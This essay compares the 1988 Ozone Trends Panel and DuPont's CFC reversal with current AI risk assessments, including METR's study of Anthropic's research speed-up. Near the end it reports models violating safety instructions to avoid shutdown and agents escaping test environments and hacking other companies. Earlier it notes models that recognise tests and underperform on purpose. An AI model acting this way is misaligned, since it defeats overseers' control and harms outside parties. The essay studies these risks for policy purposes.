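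By the time of the next revision, scientists had found falling ozone outside the tropics in both hemispheres, and in spring and summer as well as winter. In October 1991 DuPont responded to new UNEP and WMO findings by moving its own CFC deadline to 1996 (Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Will Accelerate CFC Phase-Out*, 1991). At Copenhagen in November 1992 the parties agreed to eliminate halons by 1994 and most CFCs and the two solvents by 1996, and they put binding limits on HCFCs. UNEP projected that under the London terms, ozone-destroying chlorine and bromine in the atmosphere would have grown far more slowly but could have risen quickly again later in the century. The projections included a peak only under the Copenhagen terms.

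After 1990 the technology and economics panels merged, and the remaining three panels kept reporting. For each scientific assessment, the co-chairs plan the contents with a steering group, lead authors draft the chapters, and other scientists review them by mail. Participants then agree on the conclusions at a week-long meeting. The technology panel became more of a standing adviser, publishing updates every year and helping to decide which uses of a banned chemical were essential. After 1988, reviews no longer needed a dispute to prompt them, as the Ozone Trends Panel had. The three panels produced 60 reports in their first decade.

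### What caused the tightening

DuPont's behaviour in March 1988 is the best evidence that the panel mattered. On 4 March Heckert refused the senators' request, even though the Antarctic expedition had tied the ozone hole to chlorine the previous autumn. By 24 March the company had reversed its position, while its commercial interests were much the same. The main change was the panel's report, which contradicted DuPont's 1986 argument that nobody had seen a lasting fall in global ozone.

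DuPont's managers told the story this way too. Heckert later said the company acted as soon as it had hard evidence, and another executive, Dwight Bedsole, told Congress that nobody had discussed the financial effect during the week of the decision. These accounts flatter the company, so they deserve less weight than the timing. Falkner points out that the story fits the theory of "epistemic communities", which he associates with the political scientist Peter Haas. In this theory, networks of experts who share an understanding of a problem can shift policy as their consensus grows.

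Falkner thinks DuPont's choice mattered more than the science. He argues that the panel had not presented conclusive evidence against CFCs or called for any particular policy. DuPont could have gone on defending the Montreal terms as a reasonable compromise, as most industries that used CFCs did. Heckert's letter supports Falkner's argument. Heckert had complained in it that nobody could measure the contribution of CFCs, and the panel did not measure it either. The press was not always as cautious as the panel about the cause. The Los Angeles Times' *Food Package Industry to Cut Ozone Threat* said the report indicated that CFCs were depleting the ozone layer.

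DuPont also had commercial reasons to give up CFCs. CFCs brought in only 2% of its revenue in 1987, and the two main types had not been very profitable since the late 1970s. The company expected substitutes to sell for five to ten times as much, but few customers would pay that while CFCs were still on sale. A global ban would solve this problem for the few large firms able to make the substitutes. Tolba thought industry had backed the 1987 treaty partly because its CFC patents had run out, though DuPont officials told Maxwell and Briscoe that patents had no influence.

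Maxwell and Briscoe conclude that the turning point came in 1986, when DuPont first supported international limits, and that the panel only sped up a process already under way. That seems to understate the change, since DuPont had wanted 20 to 30 years for the transition before the Montreal signing and in 1988 committed to about twelve. Still, the panel's findings cannot explain why DuPont moved first, because every producer had access to them in March 1988. The profit motive can, since DuPont had spent the most on substitutes. Its managers also expected the findings to bring faster regulation, and one of them argued that the first company to announce a phase-out would get most of the public credit. The panel could therefore have influenced DuPont by changing what its managers expected governments to do, even if it did little to change their view of the chemistry.

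Pressure for a stronger treaty was also building well before the panel reported. European and American environmental groups had called for a total phase-out in 1986. The EPA had pushed for a phase-out within ten years, but negotiators settled on a cut of half. When Thomas endorsed a phase-out in 1988, he was partly returning to his agency's earlier position. Reagan had supported the 1987 treaty against the advice of conservative aides, after his economists found that doing nothing would cost far more than controls (National Security Archive's *Ronald Reagan Climate Hero*, 2024). In November 1987, a month after the Antarctic expedition ended, American lawmakers were already asking for new negotiations.

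Accounts that date the turn to early 1988 do not always credit the panel's own discovery. Richard Benedick, the chief US negotiator of the treaty, writes that governments moved rapidly after March 1988, when scientists proved that CFCs were to blame for the Antarctic hole. The panel announced that conclusion, but the evidence came from the Antarctic expeditions. Parson (2003), in *Eliminating Chlorofluorocarbons*, traces the spread of calls for elimination to the settling of two claims made in 1985, one about Antarctic ozone and one about ozone worldwide. Because the panel reported on both together, their effects on governments are hard to separate. DuPont's refusal on 4 March is one of the few signs that the Antarctic evidence was not enough by itself.

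In Europe the panel's influence is harder to find. Falkner traces the European Community's policy change largely to West Germany, where environmental groups were campaigning against Hoechst, the country's biggest CFC manufacturer. CFCs made up only 0.5% of Hoechst's turnover. The company accepted an eventual phase-out in December 1988, after a parliamentary commission had called for a 95% cut, and by April 1989 it had set a target date of 1995. The German government then pressed its reluctant partners, mainly Britain and France, to move faster. The panel's findings may have influenced the commission or the campaigners, but Falkner does not mention them in this part of his account.

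Substitutes also arrived faster than almost anyone had expected. In 1987 electronics firms insisted they could not do without the solvent CFC-113. Within a few years they had found other ways to clean circuit boards or changed their processes so that the boards needed no cleaning, and world consumption fell from 276,700 tonnes in 1988 to 126,500 in 1992. In 1991 the Protocol's technology panel reported that industry could eliminate virtually all CFC use between 1995 and 1997, which made the Copenhagen deadlines fairly uncontroversial.

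Karen Litfin, whose 1994 book *Ozone Discourses* Falkner quotes, attributes the revisions mainly to the unprecedented ozone losses that scientists observed and the rapid progress with alternatives. According to a review of the book, India Environment Portal's *Science backs the politically correct*, she thinks the epistemic-community approach, which emphasizes expert consensus, gives only a partial picture.

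Her two causes fit the sequence of events better than the panel alone does. The evidence indicates that the panel triggered DuPont's reversal and gave the EPA a reason to call for a phase-out in 1988, about a year before the Protocol's own experts reported. But CFCs might have been phased out without the panel, because the treaty already required a review by 1990, and the Antarctic evidence and the search for substitutes were well advanced. The panel probably made the London agreement earlier and stricter than it would otherwise have been. It had much less influence on the Copenhagen deadlines, which followed newer measurements and four more years of work on substitutes.

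## AI risk assessment and the ozone precedent, 2023 to 2026

When writers on AI governance mention ozone, they tend to mean the Montreal Protocol or the standing panels that advise its parties. They do not seem to regularly discuss the 1988 panel, so anyone who offers it as a model for AI has to make the case from scratch.

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) proposed a Commission on Frontier AI, an intergovernmental body whose experts would try to agree on the risks and benefits of advanced AI. The paper's eleven authors, who included employees of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, named three existing bodies as possible models: the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), its counterpart for biodiversity, and the Montreal Protocol's Scientific Assessment Panel. They expected such a commission to struggle because there was so little research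 on the risks of advanced AI, whereas the latest IPCC assessment had drawn on 14,000 papers. They also doubted that a body with broad political representation could reach agreement, and thought the pace of change might call for "less institutionalized and politically authoritative" advisory panels. The Ozone Trends Panel was roughly that kind of body, a temporary group that studied one narrow question.

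Climate science is the other obvious precedent. *How the global community can come together to understand AI's risks*, an article on the OECD's AI site, traces the IPCC back to two meetings of scientists in Villach, Austria, in 1980 and 1985. Governments set up the IPCC in 1988, and in 1995 it found "a discernible human influence on global climate". The debate over how to assess AI has largely been about whether to copy the IPCC's design.

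### Two reports led by scientists

In November 2023 the British government hosted a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. It commissioned what became the International AI Safety Report, with the support of 28 countries and the European Union. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal and one of Ho's co-authors, chairs the report. Its secretariat is in the UK AI Security Institute, according to IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*. More than 100 experts contributed to the February 2026 edition. According to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), the experts had full discretion over the content, and an advisory panel with one nominee each from 29 nations, the UN, the OECD and the EU provided "technical feedback only".

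*The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis et al., 2024) examined how the first, interim edition was produced. The British government had set the procedures alone and given the chair full editorial control. The writers could use high-quality published sources, including work that had not been peer reviewed, because much important AI research never is. They had no way to use companies' confidential data. Members of the advisory panel could record a dissent, and Ireland's representative recorded one, objecting that the general tone was "excessively negative".

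The UN General Assembly created a second body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, in 2025. Its 40 members, who include Americans, Chinese and a Russian, serve in a personal capacity. Bengio and Maria Ressa of the Philippines co-chair the panel. It published its *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) in July and promised updates and shorter briefs during the year. Its mandate is to document consensus and disagreement without prescribing policy. The members describe the report as a broad consensus, and none has to endorse every point.

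The UN panel's main finding on loss of control, in which people can no longer direct or stop an AI system, is that nobody has reliable methods for preventing it in highly autonomous systems. The members write that the risk grows as developers give more independence to AI agents, which plan and carry out tasks with little supervision. There is no scientific guarantee that agents will follow instructions, and evidence is accumulating that some already violate them. The summary warns that the gap between what AI can do and what people can manage "may lead to catastrophic outcomes", but it gives no probability. Its wording sets no lower limit, like the ozone panel's "wholly, or in part".

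Pouget and colleagues had recommended a different design to the UN, modeled on the IPCC, whose summaries need line-by-line approval from the representatives of 195 governments. That process takes five to seven years, and critics have accused the IPCC of playing down climate impacts to reach a compromise. But governments that have approved a text are more likely to build policy on it. Pouget and colleagues therefore proposed two reports. The UN would write a slow one with governments, covering benefits as well as risks, and independent scientists would control an annual one on advanced AI. They warned that a purely scientist-led UN report might dilute the treatment of AI risk and still fail to win over governments.

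The UN chose the scientist-led design anyway. AI now has two assessments of this basic type. Bengio chairs one and co-chairs the other, and neither needs governments to approve its text. The first half of the warning looks fair so far, since the UN panel's report covers farming, schooling and children's rights as well as loss of control. On the second half, the ozone case suggests that scientists can influence policy without line-by-line approval. But the ozone scientists could feed their findings into a treaty's scheduled review, and the AI panels have no such treaty.

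*NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025), which predates the UN panel, credits Bengio's report as the leading effort to gather evidence but argues that there was no genuine mechanism for forming a scientific consensus on AI policy. It proposes that NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference, take on that job. The Ozone Trends Panel rechecked the instrument measurements, which is different from both gathering evidence and building consensus. Neither of the international AI reports does this, and their authors could hardly try, because they have no right to see company data.

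### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The closest AI counterpart to the Ozone Trends Panel's reanalysis comes from METR, a Berkeley non-profit that tests AI models. In 2026 it investigated whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. This matters for risk because AI that helps build better AI could leave less time to find and fix dangerous behaviour. The UN panel's members also think this feedback loop makes loss of control more likely.

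According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, doing the work of about two and a half full-time people. They took no payment, but Anthropic gave them free use of its models, mostly for data analysis. They interviewed about 15 employees and saw staffing data, records of the computing power used in training, and unreleased models' scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions or tasks.

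The central measurement used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines about 40 benchmarks into one scale. METR compared how fast scores had risen since October 2025 with the rate over the previous year and a half. The newer rate was 1.9 times the older one, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models gave 1.4. METR thought the last figure might be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models are. Overall, METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, though it would not be surprised if the true ratio were 1.3 or 3.

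Gille and colleagues had tested the satellite's diffuser-plate correction in a similar way, and their results left even the direction of change in doubt. METR's estimates also vary widely, but even the lowest implies some acceleration.

METR also considered the trend separately from its cause. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration. METR guessed that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of it, but described this figure as substantially uncertain and thought that other factors had probably mattered more in late 2025. The ozone panel had given no comparable figure for CFCs.

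The internal data on unreleased models makes it hard to argue that there was only a single jump, when Anthropic introduced its Mythos model, with no lasting change of pace. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone who looked only at public models could still argue this.

Access also let METR check what Anthropic had told the public. The company's public risk report in August described the speed-up from AI as significant but less than a doubling. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*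 (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models had been low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

But outsiders cannot repeat METR's analysis. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said the information could help other developers move faster. METR could publish its broad conclusions, disclose the redactions, and say which conclusions depended on them. According to Mowshowitz, the redacted material includes the analysis of bottlenecks, which bears on whether the acceleration will continue. Much of the redacted evidence was also open to several interpretations, so a second group of experts might well have read it differently.

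The ozone panel was slow to publish its full report, but CFC manufacturers could obtain the raw data and check its work. Nobody outside Anthropic and METR can check the redacted evidence. METR's study was also far smaller than the panel's and covered a single company, and METR did not have unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models. The study measured how fast AI was improving, which is closer to tracking the build-up of CFCs in the air than to finding a loss of ozone.

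### How well the comparison holds up

The ozone panel had the advantage of studying a physical quantity. A Dobson unit meant the same thing at Arosa in the 1930s as in 1986, so the panel could compare readings half a century apart once it had corrected them. AI benchmarks become less useful within a few years, as the best models score too high for the tests to distinguish clearly between them. The top score on GPQA Diamond, a test of PhD-level science, rose from 36% in 2023 to about 95% in 2026. On FrontierMath, a test of mathematical reasoning, it rose from 19% in January 2025 to 88% in 2026. Models may also have seen the answers during training. In November 2026, METR staff reported that capabilities were "getting harder to measure" (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026).

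The ozone record was also in poor shape, and the Ozone Trends Panel still got a usable trend from it, which is a reasonable answer to complaints about noisy AI data. Combined indices such as Epoch's are an attempt to build a long record from short-lived tests. But the ozone panel could repair its data because it had Komhyr's standard instrument to check them against, and AI evaluators have nothing as stable. Some models can also recognise a test, and the UN panel's members warn that a model might then deliberately perform worse on it, a problem that ozone scientists did not have.

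Secrecy seems a more serious obstacle than measurement. NASA led the ozone panel and owned the satellite data that the panel found to be wrong. This was awkward for NASA, but the agency did not lose a market over it. AI developers hold the equivalent data and compete with one another. According to the United Nations panel, government experts mostly see the test results that developers choose to share. The Global Observatory's *Four Ways the International Scientific Panel on AI Should Approach AI Risk* (2025) classifies UN risk assessments by who collects the data and who analyses them, and for advanced AI the company under assessment usually collects the data.

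Pouget and colleagues suggested that trusted intermediaries receive confidential data and pass on filtered or anonymised results. METR's work shows that a company will sometimes agree to something like this. It also shows the weakness of a voluntary arrangement, since Anthropic decided what the public could read. Mowshowitz, who praised the company for allowing the study at all, wants Congress to subpoena the full version.

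#### Damage and mechanism

Antarctic ozone loss had already happened by 1986, whereas the worst outcomes that people fear from AI have not. According to the UN panel, this leaves governments with a dilemma, because by the time they have firm evidence, it may be too late to act on it. The difference is easy to exaggerate, however. The Montreal Protocol's first limits rested largely on forecasts, and for eleven years after 1974 scientists had no clear evidence of loss to support the theory of ozone depletion.

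AI also has a growing record of misbehaviour. In laboratory tests, models have violated safety instructions to avoid being shut down. *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that in the summer of 2026, agents belonging to OpenAI and Anthropic escaped supposedly secure internal environments and hacked into other companies. Their targets included the AI model host Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents attacked in July.

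These incidents resemble the balloon flights of 1975, which confirmed an important step in the theory of ozone depletion but did not show how much ozone would be lost. An agent's escape from a test environment shows that containment can fail and that agents sometimes take unauthorised actions, but not how likely a more capable system is to escape control permanently. A panel could usefully examine the logs of such incidents, determine what caused each one, and state separately how confident it is about the larger risk.

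Explaining the incidents would be harder than explaining the ozone hole, because experts do not agree on a mechanism. Ho and colleagues noted in 2023 that experts disagreed even about whether advanced AI could cause human extinction. Scientists also disagreed about the cause of the ozone hole when the panel began work, but the chlorine monoxide measurements of 1987 largely settled the question. One possible counterpart for AI is a classifier trained on a model's internal activity to detect properties such as honesty. The method is still developing, and outsiders can test it on a closed model only if the developer gives them access to that activity.

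#### Time

The ozone panel took 17 months to reach its conclusions. METR measures AI progress partly by how long a human expert would need to do the software tasks that agents can complete. The UN panel cites an estimate that this length has doubled every 4.6 months since late 2024. At that rate, it would grow about 13-fold in 17 months. The ozone panel's results on 1969 to 1986 were still useful in 1988 because the same chemicals were still entering the same atmosphere. By contrast, METR's November review of Anthropic's risk report covered models from July.

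The most direct reply is an essay in Planned Obsolescence by a writer who works at METR, who concedes that science is slow because it accepts only certain kinds of evidence. Svante Arrhenius estimated the warming effect of carbon dioxide in 1896, about 80 years before there was a scientific consensus. AI has already advanced too quickly for some of METR's experiments. A randomised trial found that early-2025 AI tools seemed to slow software developers down slightly. When METR's researchers tried to study tools from later that year, participants dropped out or changed what they worked on because they did not want to do their usual tasks without AI.

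The author nevertheless thinks a consensus strong enough to support serious technical standards could form in time. People once argued about whether anyone would build AI agents or connect them to the internet, and those questions now have answers. More researchers take catastrophic risks seriously with each new model, and plenty of evidence remains unused. Progress in AI could therefore also advance the science of its risks.

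This is plausible for narrow questions. METR finished its study in eleven weeks, and the ozone panel worked quickly once it had two specific claims to check, although the underlying dispute was twelve years old. It is less convincing for the broad question of whether advanced AI will escape human control, where more incidents will not necessarily lead experts to agree. The author does not expect the evidence ever to match that on greenhouse gases or tobacco.

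### The objection that CFCs were easy to replace

In September 2024 Tom Dlal marked the Montreal Protocol's 37th anniversary on the Effective Altruism Forum, calling the treaty one of the greatest examples of international cooperation. A commenter objected that people wrongly treat it as an encouraging precedent for much harder problems such as AI, because a few companies made CFCs in a few plants and switching to substitutes was very easy. Someone replied that AI is also concentrated, in a handful of laboratories in one country, so a temporary pause would not be that hard.

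Both sides overstate their case. The switch looks easy mainly in hindsight, since the electronics firms resisted it at first. A small number of companies build the leading AI models, but they are not all in one country. According to the UN panel, American institutions produced 59 notable models in 2025 and Chinese institutions produced 35.

In any case, the objection is about how hard it is to act on a finding, and a method of assessment can be sound even when the remedy is expensive. The satellite's diffuser plate would have aged just as fast, and ozone over North Dakota would have fallen just as far, if nobody had invented a substitute for CFCs.

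The cost of the remedy matters to an assessor in one respect, because it affects how much companies will cooperate. CFCs were a minor business for DuPont, but AI models are the main business of Anthropic and OpenAI, so these companies have much more to lose from an unwelcome finding. They also control the data, whereas public agencies held most of the ozone records.
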